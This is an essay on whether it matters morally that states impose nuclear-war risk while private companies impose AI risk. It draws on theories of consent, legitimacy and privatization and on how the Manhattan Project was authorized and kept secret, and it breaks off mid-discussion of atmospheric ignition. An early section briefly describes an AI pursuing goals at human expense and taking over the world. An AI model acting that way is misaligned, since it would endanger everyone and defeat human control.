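# States and Private Companies as Imposers of Civilization-Scale Risk

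## The question and the two cases

Many people who study or build nuclear weapons or advanced artificial intelligence think these technologies could kill a large share of humanity or permanently wreck its institutions. A chance of harm on that scale is a civilization-scale risk. States own the nuclear weapons, while private companies build nearly all of the most capable AI systems. Most of the people endangered by either technology never agreed to the risk. Philosophers, officials and some of the companies' own staff disagree about whether it matters morally that a government imposes one of these risks and a business the other.

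### Who holds the weapons and who builds the models

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge its arsenal. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), they together had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 4,012 of these were deployed with missiles and aircraft, including between 2,100 and 2,200 on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

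A nuclear war would harm countries that took no part in it, mostly through smoke. Burning cities would send black smoke into the stratosphere, where it could block sunlight for years. The ground below would become colder and drier, and harvests would shrink. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) reviews the models. A war between India and Pakistan that put 5 million metric tons of smoke into the stratosphere would cut world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12% in the first year. Smaller wars of this kind could threaten one to two billion people with famine. In the largest scenario, a war between the United States and Russia with 150 million tons of smoke, about 6 billion people would starve.

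That last number comes from a harsh scenario in which international trade stops and each country gives as many people as it can enough food to keep working, and everyone else none. Nobody knows how thoroughly a modern city would burn, or how much of the smoke would rise high enough to stay up. But the models leave out fallout, lost fertilizer and social collapse, so Robock and colleagues think the estimates are probably too low. Research in the 1980s already implied that virtually every country would suffer, whether or not it was in the war, according to a 2025 report by the US National Academies.

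In AI, by contrast, companies build most of the notable models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a hand-picked list of such models from the research group Epoch AI. Of the 95 listed for 2025, companies produced 87, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and the Chinese firm Alibaba 11. The list extends beyond the most capable current systems, known as the frontier, but there is little sign of governments building frontier systems themselves.

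The argument that these companies endanger everyone is roughly that it is possible to build a machine far better than any human at the skills needed to take over the world, and that it may be possible soon. Unless its makers align it, meaning they give it goals that fit human interests, it may pursue other goals at human expense. Nobody yet knows how to align such a machine reliably. A more mundane danger is that people misuse the models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) points out that this kind of harm happens after release and through other people's actions, whereas a missile launch could kill multitudes in half an hour.

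The AI case is odd because many of the people warning of the risk work for the companies accused of creating it. Anthropic, one of the leading companies, warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A month before the prospectus, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that AI firms were "gambling with our lives", and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there and did not resign, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

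Outside experts also give high probabilities, though for a looser definition of disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgments of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. Even assuming that companies and governments took every cost-effective precaution, the experts put the probability of catastrophe above 10% for five of the 24. All these figures are opinions about an event with no precedent, but the risk is worth debating even if a reader discounts them heavily.

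### Risk imposition, authority, legitimacy and consent

To impose a risk is to choose to expose others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm ever comes. Someone who makes toast in a block of flats exposes the neighbors upstairs to a minute chance of dying in a fire. Many philosophers hold that people have a right against this, in addition to their right not to be harmed, but *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) notes that attempts to define the right exactly run into notorious puzzles. One is that if the right had no exceptions, cooking, driving and keeping a dog would all violate it. So there must be some limit below which imposing a risk is permissible, and that limit could conceivably depend on who imposes the risk.

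It also seems to matter whether people can avoid the risk. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts the danger from a liquefied natural gas plant, which its neighbors mostly bear involuntarily, with the danger from eating saturated fat. Nuclear war and runaway AI are like the gas plant, except that people can't escape them by moving away.

Authority is a right to give orders. When a teacher sets homework, she expects her say-so to be a reason for the pupils to do it. A stranger who walked in and set the same exercise would give them no such reason. The example of the teacher comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) uses his work to distinguish effective authority, which gets people to obey, from legitimate authority, which has the right it claims.

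Legitimacy is the moral right to make a decision that binds or endangers others. It is distinct from public acceptance, which means that people trust or approve of whoever decides. If the treasurer of a residents' association won the post through a miscounted vote, the residents might be delighted with the treasurer's work, but the post would still belong to someone else. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" for people's belief that those in power have this right, and much social science still does, but here it means the right itself. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) uses Anthropic as an example to draw a related distinction between an AI company being open and serious about the principles it builds into its models and having the public's permission.

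The idea of legitimacy fits this question awkwardly, because political philosophers developed it mainly to explain when a state may rule its own people. Endangering people is a different activity from ruling them. OpenAI gives no orders to a fisherman in Ghana, and neither does the United States when it keeps a missile on alert. Even if a government has every right to tax and police its own citizens, it needs a further argument to show that it may risk the lives of foreigners.

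Consent is permission from the person who will bear the consequences. A medical patient can refuse an operation that every doctor in the hospital recommends, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes this as a single non-expert's veto power. In the seventeenth century, John Locke held that nobody may come under another's political power without their own consent, although he let tacit consent count, which makes the requirement much easier to meet.

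### The taxi at the bridge

The mathematician Olle Häggström has made the case against the AI companies in a way that clearly shows the role of consent. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) opens with you in a taxi with your two closest family members. The bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver asks you whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so you of course decline.

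Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release a model called GPT-5. He lists three differences from the taxi case and thinks each gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. Nobody has a reliable figure for the probability of catastrophe. The stakes are vastly larger on both sides, since the product might do a great deal of good and the loss might be eight billion lives instead of four. Altman, unlike the driver, has not asked the people he would put at risk. Häggström also names one government precedent for a gamble with everything on the planet, the US Trinity test of the first atomic bomb in 1945.

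How small would the probability have to be before a release was acceptable? Häggström tries one in a million. The expected number of deaths is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill:

$$10^{-6} \times 8 \times 10^{9} = 8{,}000$$

The 8,000 deaths are an average over many such gambles. In any one of them, almost certainly nobody dies, and very rarely everybody does. Häggström calls the figure "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on" and gives it very serious weight, but he does not treat it as decisive. The calculation multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss, as Pascal's Wager does, and decision theorists have never settled when that is sound. Counting people who do not exist yet can make the total almost as large as one likes. If extinction also rules out the $10^{16}$ future people of one conservative estimate,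 the same one-in-a-million chance comes to ten billion expected deaths.

The caution about Pascalian reasoning applies to tiny probabilities, so it has little bearing on the estimates quoted earlier, which were not tiny. At 10%, the multiplication gives 800 million expected deaths.

Some people would accept a risk well above one in a million. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would tolerate up to a 2% chance of extinction for the benefits AI might bring, including protection from other dangers. Häggström replies that such a limit is useless if it applies to each release separately. If every new model carried an independent 2% chance of ending the species, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be $0.98^n$, which falls below one half at the thirty-fifth release. In the nuclear case, a yearly chance of war that looks tolerable likewise adds up over a century.

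The 8,000 expected deaths come from multiplying a probability by a number of people, and the calculation doesn't include who imposes the risk. The figure would be the same if an army had released the model with the same chance of disaster, just as the chance of a crash would still be 1% if a police officer were driving the taxi. If the identity of the imposer matters, it must matter through something other than this figure. It may affect the inputs, because some kinds of organization are more careful than others or take risks for the sake of more valuable things. Or it may bear on something expected deaths do not measure, such as whether the decision was the imposer's to make.

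### Why nobody can ask everyone

The taxi driver can ask the three passengers for their consent. Asking stops working well before eight billion people, because real consent includes the power to refuse, and a single refusal would stop the project. If all but one person in a million said yes to GPT-5, about 8,000 people would still have said no. As Häggström says, giving each of them a veto would amount to banning every undertaking that affects large numbers of people, and would have prevented most of the technical progress behind modern wealth. Without a veto, some people face the risk without having agreed to it and cannot opt out, so it is misleading to call the arrangement informed consent.

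The medical model has other difficulties. It assumes that one can list the people whose permission is needed, and here the list would have to include children and perhaps people not yet born. It also assumes that the patient accepts or rejects a finished proposal. A public that could only say yes or no to GPT-5 would have had no part in deciding what OpenAI should build.

Häggström wants the companies to get what he calls democratically legitimate collective consent before they go ahead. This would require elections with AI risk at the center of the campaigns and voters who understand the subject, and he saw neither in 2025. He would require consent even if the technology turned out to be safe, because its makers expect it to transform work and most of the rest of society.

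This is a bigger shift than the shared word "consent" suggests, because the losers of an election have to live with the result. A voter who opposed GPT-5 and lost would face the same risk as before, despite having said no. The justification could be that a fair public procedure may bind the people it outvotes, which is a claim about legitimacy. The standard requires a vote on the risk itself, so democratic states do not meet it by holding elections about other things, although the claim seems to favor them over companies, which have no such procedure. A national election would also leave out most of the world's eight billion people.

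### Three answers

If a government took over an AI company and changed nothing else, keeping the same engineers, models, safeguards and release dates, would the risk be any easier to justify?

One answer is yes, because being a state matters in itself. On this view, decisions about a population's survival belong to a body that acts in the population's name, and a private firm has no right to make them, however careful it is. Anyone who holds this view has to explain what gives a state that right, whether every state has it, including North Korea, and how it extends to people abroad.

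Another answer is that the takeover changes nothing yet, but might. On this view, being a state matters only because of what tends to come with it: tighter control over the decision, motives other than profit, and officials who must explain themselves and can lose their jobs. A state would have no advantage over a company if it lacked these features, or if the company somehow had them too. The question is then largely empirical and depends on how nuclear states and AI companies behave. If the two turned out to be equally secretive and equally hard to hold to account, this answer would in practice be the same as the view that the imposer's identity is irrelevant.

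On that last view, a death counts the same whether the person starves after a war or dies because of a machine, and 8,000 expected deaths count the same whoever imposes the risk. The view is compatible with condemning both impositions or excusing both, but not with holding one to a lower standard because of who is in charge. The taxi driver is a problem for this view, because most people feel that it counted for something that he asked, even though asking didn't change the odds.

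## Whether only a public authority may impose such a risk

In 2009 the Israeli Supreme Court struck down a law that would have let private companies run prisons. It held that a company with economic motives violates prisoners' human rights by holding them at all, even if it treats them exactly as the state's prison service would. In *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, the law professor Alexander Volokh (2026) objects that the court simply assumed public bodies to be public-spirited and private ones to care only about money. Still, the judgment is a clear example of the view that being a state matters in itself. The philosophers who defend this view have mostly written about prisons, armies and welfare offices, so their arguments need some extending to cover the risk of killing everyone.

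### Acting in the public's name

Suppose a judge sentences a thief to two years in prison, and a volunteer who hears of the sentence locks the thief in a decent cell for exactly two years. In *The Case Against Privatization*, the legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel (2012) would say that the volunteer has conformed to the state's order without executing it. The thief has lost two years but has not been punished, because punishment expresses a community's condemnation and the volunteer can't condemn anyone on the community's behalf. They argue similarly that killing in a war of self-defense is justified, if at all, as a political community's fight for its own public good, and that a mercenary's killing is not the community's act. In *Inherently Public Goods*, Dorfman and Harel (2024) call things that private parties cannot provide even in principle "inherently public goods."

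For Dorfman and Harel, an official must defer, which means putting the community's judgment about how to do the job in place of their own. Someone can wear a uniform and draw a government salary without being an official in this sense, and a contractor who does the job well by their own standards is not deferring. Nobody can consult the legislature every minute, so officials have to defer through an institution. As Volokh explains, they must belong to a shared practice that works out what the public interest requires, and politicians must be able to step in and change its course. When both conditions hold, officials act in the citizens' name, and the citizens bear some responsibility for what they do. Dorfman and Harel still consider a kindly ruler a tyrant if he acts for the people's benefit but not in their name.

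The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli (2024) defends a similar conclusion in *The Privatized State: A Reply to My Critics*, on Kantian grounds she first set out in a 2020 book. People live close enough together to get in each other's way, so each of them needs rights, meaning secure space in which to pursue their own ends. But if one farmer alone decides where his field stops and his neighbor's begins, he subjects the neighbor to his will, however fairly he draws the line. Kantians call such a will unilateral. Everyone's rights are only provisional until an institution expresses the will of all, which Kantians call omnilateral. A state makes those rights conclusive, and Cordelli thinks only a democratic state can do it. The state exists to free citizens from subjection to private wills, and a government that hands its powers to companies puts them back under such wills.

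On this view, people can lack freedom even when nobody interferes with them. Cordelli's example is a philanthropist who only adds to the options of the people he helps. They are still unfree if their ability to pursue their ends depends on the will of a private party who answers to nobody.

Cordelli also thinks that good results don't make a decision public. In her example, lawmakers have a mandate to pass a law that creates 1,000 jobs. Wealthy donors promise them favors for passing an identical law, and they pass it because of that promise. The citizens get the jobs they asked for, and the donors never deliver the favors. Cordelli says that, because of their reasons for acting, the lawmakers still carried out the donors' will.

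Cordelli's book has a less clear-cut example, a real welfare contractor called WorkOpts. Its contracts required it to serve 1,200 people a year and place at least 10% of them in jobs. Its parent company also required an 8% profit, and the time caseworkers spent on each person fell drastically. The managers formally met the contract terms, but in her view they still didn't act in the government's name, because they read every obligation with the profit target in mind.

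### Extending the argument to risk

These are arguments about functions that a state has and gives away. No state gave away the building of frontier AI, because the companies started it themselves. An argument against the companies therefore has to start from the risk:

1. Exposing everyone to possible death needs justification in their name.
2. Only public institutions can act in people's name.
3. So a private firm may not expose everyone to possible death, however careful it is.

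The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the first premise is about justifying something in people's name and the second is about doing it. A legislature could justify an activity in the public's name and then license a company to carry it out. That would be public authorization, which is permission from institutions entitled to decide for the public, but not public execution, in which state officials carry out the activity themselves. The first premise would have to require public execution to rule out private firms altogether.

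Dorfman and Harel's theory gives a good reason to keep a nuclear deterrent out of private hands, but a much weaker reason to take AI away from companies. Their argument doesn't cover private owners deciding who may enter their land, because an owner doesn't claim to speak for everybody. OpenAI doesn't claim to speak for everybody either when it trains a model. A bigger difficulty, as Volokh notes, is that they apply their argument about war only to wars for an interest of the state, such as self-defense. They allow that anyone may fight a humanitarian war, because its purpose doesn't belong to any particular state. OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, which sounds much more like humanitarian intervention than national defense.

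Cordelli's account fits the case better, though not perfectly. Her main target is the power to change people's rights and duties, and a fisherman in Ghana has the same legal rights and duties after OpenAI releases a dangerous model as before. But his ability to pursue any end now depends on whether the company handled the risk correctly. He depends on OpenAI much as the poor depend on the philanthropist, and the company's carefulness does no more to justify this dependence than the philanthropist's kindness does. His dependence is probably the best reason to accept the first premise.

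### Holding states to private standards

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks that people are far too willing to excuse conduct because a state does it. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2013), he describes a man named Sam who demands money from his neighbors for a charity that helps his poor nephews and nieces, and cages anyone who refuses. Almost everyone thinks Sam is behaving badly, including people who think a government ought to do much the same thing. Huemer asks what could explain the difference.

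Huemer rejects the usual justifications for the state's special authority. He never agreed to a social contract, and staying in the country doesn't count as agreeing, since treating it as consent assumes the state already has the right to make people leave. Nor does a majority vote confer authority. If five of your friends want to rob you and three don't, the robbery is still wrong. The need to prevent chaos would justify only as much coercion as that requires. Huemer concludes that a government is subject to the same moral constraints as a private agent.

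Huemer's view holds states and corporations to the same moral standard, but it does not defend the AI companies. If a corporation could not permissibly keep hydrogen bombs on alert to protect its interests, neither could a state in the same circumstances. A state's circumstances might differ from a corporation's. Huemer accepts that coercion is sometimes necessary to avert a disaster, and a state with a nuclear-armed enemy could argue that it faces such a case. But anyone else in the same danger could argue the same.

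Most people reject this conclusion about taxes, and they may be right to. It is easier to accept for risks to foreigners, because the defenses of state authority that Huemer attacks apply only to the people a state governs.

Huemer judges Sam and the state by rights that exist before either of them acts. Cordelli would object to this starting point. She rejects what she calls the "interchangeability assumption", the idea that public and private action are just alternative means to ends that one can define independently. In her view, only a public institution can conclusively settle what Sam's neighbors own.

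That is plausible about property but much less so about killing, because incinerating a city would surely wrong its residents even if they had no state. Risk is somewhere in between. As the puzzles about toast and driving suggest, there is no natural threshold above which a chance of killing someone is too high to impose on them. Somebody has to set one, and a company that does so alone substitutes its own judgment for everyone else's, like the farmer with his boundary. This is a good argument for having a public body set the limit, but it doesn't show that the state has to run whatever falls within it, any more than a public land registry requires the state to run the farms.

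Joseph Raz's *The Problem of Authority* revises and defends a different test, the service conception. Its central condition for a body to have authority over people is that they would act better on the reasons they already have by following its orders than by relying on their own judgment. A sailor in a strange harbor, for example, has good reason to avoid the rocks and will probably do so more reliably by obeying the pilot. A further condition is that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself, so an expert on marriage, if there were one, couldn't order anyone to marry. Neither condition requires the body to be a state. A government could have authority over the safety of medicines but none over a subject it handles badly.

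The theory is about giving orders, but one could adapt it to risk by asking who would best serve the people in danger by deciding for them. A company might then argue that it understands its models better than any ministry does. That is probably true, but knowing how to train a model is different from knowing whether its benefits are worth a chance of extinction. People may also be entitled to a say in whether their own families survive, even if they would decide badly.

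Democracy is a difficult case for Raz too. *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that his central condition does not correctly identify when a democratic authority is legitimate. Cordelli thinks we would choose a democratic government over an enlightened dictator, even if the dictator made better decisions. Raz could agree only by treating government as one of the matters where deciding for ourselves matters more than deciding well. His theory would then require that the public have some say, but the mere fact that a state was in charge would still not count toward legitimacy.

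### Who can speak for everyone

Volokh doubts that anybody can act in the public's name in the way that Dorfman and Harel require. A friend who learns all about your tastes and buys you a present still buys it for you, and you didn't choose it. A government would find it even harder to act in the public's name, because it must defer to millions of people who disagree. Dorfman and Harel respond by relaxing this requirement. They say an institution need only be "sufficiently representative" overall, and that people who disagree about policy may still agree about procedures. Volokh thinks this concedes his point, and that representative government always acts for people and never in their name. That seems too strict, because even partial representation could distinguish a parliament from a company's board.

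But the difficulty is much worse for a risk to the whole world. An American official is supposed to defer to the American public and doesn't try to defer to Ghana's. So on Dorfman and Harel's account, the United States doesn't act in a Ghanaian's name when it puts him in danger. Even if only public institutions can act in people's name, it may be that no existing institution can do so for everyone.

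Some states don't qualify as public authorities even within their own borders. Dorfman and Harel define "public" by how an institution works, so the officials of a corrupt dictatorship who enforce the law for their own benefit are not public officials. On that definition, North Korea's arsenal may already be in private hands, and how far a democracy's arsenal counts as public depends on who actually controls the weapons. The definition keeps the theory from approving every regime that runs a state, but it also means that an institution's right to impose the risk no longer depends on its being a state.

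The same definition could cover some companies. Dorfman and Harel admit that a private firm's employees would count as public officials if the firm gave up its own purposes and deferred to the state in everything it was hired to do, but they call this possibility "fantastic". Volokh responds by imagining a firm called Rent-a-Bureaucrat, which trains civil servants cheaply and lends them to government agencies. They wear the agency's uniform, obey its managers and have the usual job protections. The firm keeps the part of their pay that would otherwise have gone on student loans, and its shareholders get rich. This arrangement meets every condition for acting in the public's name, yet the firm remains a private business. Companies routinely agree to follow instructions if they are paid enough, so Volokh concludes that the real complaint is about badly written contracts.

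Dorfman and Harel answer that a private firm has a right, within the terms of its contract, to pursue its own interests against the public's wishes, whereas an official has only a mandate that the public may withdraw. They accept that independent agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, are public. But Volokh objects that a government has to get a law changed to redirect such an agency, while it can let a firm's contract expire, or break it and pay damages.

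He seems to be right about contractors, but a frontier AI company is in a different position. As he notes, a firm bidding to run a prison had no prior freedom to run one, so it can't complain about the terms. An AI company owns its models and doesn't need a government contract to train the next one. Unless there is a law to the contrary, it has the kind of right against the public that Dorfman and Harel describe. A legislature could take away much of that right by statute, so the AI case depends heavily on the statute's terms.

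Lisa Herzog (2023), in *Is the privatization of state functions always, and only intrinsically, wrong?*, makes a similar criticism of Cordelli. She is not convinced that private institutions always fail to express the will of all, and she thinks that many privatizations are wrong for several reasons at once. This should make us careful about our intuitions. Someone who feels that OpenAI has no right to gamble with the world might be reacting to its being private, but also to secrecy, the pursuit of profit or the lack of any remedy for victims. The imaginary takeover that changes only the owner removes only the first of these, and it isn't obvious that this would remove most of the wrong.

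### Officials whom nobody elected

If a company's decision wrongs people because it is unilateral, the same objection may apply to a nationalized OpenAI, where the civil servant who signed the release order would also be unelected.

Cordelli thinks this is a serious problem, because laws always leave officials a lot of discretion. To address it, her book proposes that elected politicians direct the agencies and that officials follow a professional ethos that excludes private aims. Agency boards would also include members of the public, chosen by lot from the people affected, who could veto regulations.

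The critics doubt that this is enough, or that it would be an improvement. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice* (2022) argues that officials and contractors do not differ starkly in how free they are to pursue their own purposes, and that making a bureaucracy democratic enough would defeat the point of having one. Anna Stilz, in *Kantian democracy and public administration*, suggests that Cordelli should be open to abolishing bureaucracy eventually. Volokh asks why a veto by a dozen people chosen by lot isn't also unilateral. In *The Privatized State, Output Legitimacy, and Market Structure* (2024), Pietro Maffettone, who spends most of his time in southern Italy, says that people there would find it odd to worry that politicians and voters give the bureaucracy too little guidance. He isn't confident that oversight by his fellow citizens would improve his life.

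Another difficulty is that Harel himself argues, in *The Kantian case against democracy* (2023), that a democratic vote is neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimacy in Kant's sense. He imagines a country of cat-lovers and dog-lovers in which each faction oppresses the other whenever it holds power. The laws there all have majority support without expressing the will of all.

Cordelli has replies to most of these objections. She says the ethos belongs to the office, so citizens don't depend on an individual official's good character. Since nobody can inspect an official's motives, she would judge them by institutional proxies, such as a duty of loyalty, secure tenure and limits on lobbying. She argues that people can recognize a bad regulation without being able to write one, just as they can spot a biased history syllabus without being able to design a good one. She adds that legitimacy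 comes in degrees, and that developed democracies can reach a respectable standard. She replies to Maffettone that freedom from an alien will should not be traded for somewhat better outcomes.

That last reply is hard to accept when one of the outcomes is extinction, which would leave no one to govern themselves. The appeal to degrees is more persuasive, but it creates a problem for her case. If legitimacy comes in degrees and we measure it by proxies, a government laboratory with weak oversight could score lower than a company under strict oversight. Whether it would is partly an empirical question, and Volokh complains that Cordelli's framework provides no way to choose between two imperfectly legitimate arrangements.

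### A license or a government laboratory

Private airlines fly over the houses of people who never agreed to it, and private chemical plants store substances that could kill a neighborhood. In the United States, private companies own most of the nuclear power reactors, under licenses from a federal commission. These firms impose lethal risks on strangers, and few people think they do wrong merely by being private. People expect a public body to decide how much danger is acceptable and to make the firms stay within that limit. So public authorization seems to be enough for ordinary lethal risks. If the first premise required the state to carry out the risky activity itself, it would rule out private airlines.

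Joseph Heath, in *Debating privatization*, thinks the Kantian arguments are sound for a very small number of "core" state operations and of little use for anything else. His example is Canada, where the government insures everyone's health but private providers deliver most of the care. When some radiologists bought MRI machines and opened clinics outside the hospitals, critics denounced this as privatization. Ontario spent over $30 million bringing the machines back, which did nothing to shorten waiting times. Heath questions why it should matter who owns the machines if the public insurance covers every patient.

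Heath prefers to judge each privatization separately, mainly by its efficiency. Martin O'Neill (2023), in *Public Provision in Democratic Societies*, agrees that some cases are harmless but thinks this test leaves out too much. He imagines a parent who treats four children equally by giving each vouchers for the parent's time and attention. Even if this system were efficient, it would be a strange way to love one's children. Dorfman and Harel (2015), in *Against Privatization as Such*, add that judging one service at a time misses the gradual loss of shared public responsibility. Volokh doubts that this loss is inevitable, since citizens might watch an unpopular contractor more closely than they watched the public agency.

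Perhaps staking the survival of a whole population is a core operation of the state, even though running an airline isn't. It resembles the decision to go to war, which few people would leave to a company. This comparison supports a public decision about whether to run the risk, but it leaves open who should employ the engineers. Private contractors did much of the work of the Manhattan Project, and that alone didn't give them the power to decide whether to use the bomb.

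Irreversibility also matters. Aviation law works partly by correcting its mistakes. After a crash, investigators find the cause, and the regulator changes a rule or grounds the fleet. The public can withdraw its permission, which gives it something like the standing power to intervene that Dorfman and Harel require of public institutions. Nobody would be left to withdraw permission after a catastrophe that killed everyone. A license for this kind of risk would therefore have to come before the danger, and the public would need the power to stop the work partway through. This doesn't favor government laboratories over private ones, because extinction would be permanent whichever caused it.

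Cordelli's reply to Heath offers a better argument for having governments do the work themselves. The more a government outsources, she says, the more it depends on companies that can threaten to take their resources elsewhere. Its experts leave for higher salaries. Eventually it lacks the basic information it needs to choose competent contractors and enforce their contracts, and the contractors fill the gaps at their own discretion. These effects build up over many decisions, so a test applied to one case at a time will miss them.

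Most AI companies aren't government contractors, but the same problem would arise if they needed licenses. An aviation regulator can test a wing until it breaks, but no comparable test exists for a machine far more capable than its makers, and the people best placed to devise one often work for the companies. If a regulator had to take a company's word for the danger, the public would have authorized the risk on paper, but the company would in effect still have decided alone.

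Volokh replies to Cordelli that monitoring a job and doing it take different skills. He can tell whether house painters have done good work even though he can't paint a house. He can judge the painters by looking at the finished wall, but with a dangerous model the evidence might come too late. Still, a government could hire people who understand the models and give them access to the companies' work without taking the companies over. The government would need to do the work itself only if it couldn't learn enough in any other way. That would be a practical reason, based on what officials need to know rather than on any special standing of the state.

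So the conclusion that no private firm may impose a civilization-scale risk is too strong. A more defensible conclusion is that no firm may do so on its own authority, however careful it is, because it has no right to decide how much risk is acceptable. The same applies to a government agency that acts without permission from anyone entitled to give it.

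## Authorization and secrecy in nuclear programs and AI companies

If a government agency also needs permission before it endangers a population, an obvious program to check is the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. An elected president ordered it, the Army ran it, and Congress approved the money, though almost no members knew what it was for.

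### Roosevelt's approval

Gosling (2010) traces the approvals for the American atomic bomb in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history. President Franklin Roosevelt set up a committee to study uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him that Germany might be working on a bomb. Two years later, a group of British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible. Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office, took their findings to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on October 9, 1941. Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost, but not to start production without coming back to him. He said he could find a way to pay for it.

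An American committee under the physicist Arthur Compton broadly confirmed the British findings in November and estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. Roosevelt replied in January 1942 with a handwritten OK and added, "I think you had best keep this in your own safe". By then, five men were responsible for broad policy: Bush, Wallace, Harvard's president James Conant, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall. Of the five, only Wallace held elected office. The Army took over most of the work later that year and put an engineer, Leslie Groves, in charge.

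The Manhattan Project had a kind of public authorization. Roosevelt was the elected president and commander in chief, and the people building the bomb answered to him through a clear chain of command. No AI executive has a mandate like that. But the project fell far short of the standard Häggström sets for AI companies, an election fought over the risk itself, because the voters who re-elected Roosevelt in 1944 did not know about the bomb.

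### What Congress knew

The War Department first paid for the atomic bomb with funds that Congress had voted for the Army Corps of Engineers and for "Expediting Production". By 1944 this wasn't enough, so Stimson, Marshall and Bush asked the leaders of the House for more, and asked them to hide the money and discourage questions about it. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson describes how Congress then approved $800 million for the bomb, with only seven or eight members aware of it. One senator was invited by telephone an hour before a secret briefing, and was told not to let even his staff know where he was going. Edmondson went through the floor debates on the bill and found no real discussion of what was in it.

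In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), Under Secretary Robert Patterson reported to Stimson that he had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion, and had then declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee didn't object, but Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on another spending subcommittee, did. Engel had been trying to visit the project for a year. He told Patterson that it was his duty to find out what the department was buying, and threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson answered that he didn't know the nature of the project himself, and reproached Engel for having dictated a letter about it to a stenographer. He advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being.

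Senator Harry Truman led a committee on waste in war spending. The War Department refused to let the committee visit the Manhattan Project's plant in Washington State, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded Truman to drop his inquiry, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Stimson did not explain the project to him fully until Truman became president in April 1945.

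Information about the Manhattan Project leaked despite the secrecy. Members of Congress heard rumors from constituents, as one would expect when about 120,000 people worked on the project. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) takes its count of leak investigations from the project's own declassified history. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, once caught one of the briefed congressmen talking to a reporter about the project. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American wouldn't write about it, and the reporter didn't.

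The best defense of this arrangement is that the country was at war and many of the scientists feared Germany would get the bomb first. A legislature may also sensibly trust a few of its members with a secret, but the members of Congress never agreed to do so. Their leaders decided for them. Dorfman and Harel's theory of public action requires that politicians be able to step in and change an institution's course. Engel had the office and the determination to step in, and the War Department responded by managing him. Most of his colleagues voted for the money without knowing what it was for, so their votes didn't authorize building an atomic bomb.

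The Nation (2025) recounts one complaint from the time that wartime secrecy had denied the public any chance to debate an irrevocable decision, and describes growing unease among the project's scientists in Chicago.

### The one-dollar contract

Private companies did much of the work on the Manhattan Project. Groves recruited Union Carbide, Tennessee Eastman, DuPont, General Electric, Westinghouse, Chrysler and dozens of others, according to the Nuclear Museum. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the project's plant and payroll to those of the whole American car industry.

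DuPont, the chemical company that built the plutonium plants, didn't want the job. According to the Nuclear Museum, people had called it a war profiteer for selling gunpowder in the First World War, and its president agreed only after a call from Roosevelt. The company insisted that its fee be one dollar and that the government own all the patents. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reports that DuPont later accepted the same fee for building the hydrogen bomb plant, with the government paying all its costs.

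The atomic bomb was built partly by private companies. DuPont resembled Volokh's imaginary Rent-a-Bureaucrat, except that its shareholders didn't get rich from the work. The government set the goal, owned the results and could decide whether to continue. OpenAI and Anthropic do all of this themselves, and that difference would remain even if the same engineers had done the work in both cases.

### Whether the bomb would ignite the air

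In the summer of 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be the project's scientific director, took a train to Michigan to discuss it with Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that, by Compton's later account, the two concluded that they needed further experiments to rule it out. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* says they also decided that they had to continue work on the bomb while they tried to work out the risk, because the Germans might be ahead.

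The worry was about nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. If the bomb heated the air enough, pairs of nitrogen nuclei could fuse into magnesium and throw off a fast helium nucleus, called an alpha particle:

$$^{14}\mathrm{N} + {}^{14}\mathrm{N} \rightarrow {}^{24}\mathrm{Mg} + \alpha$$

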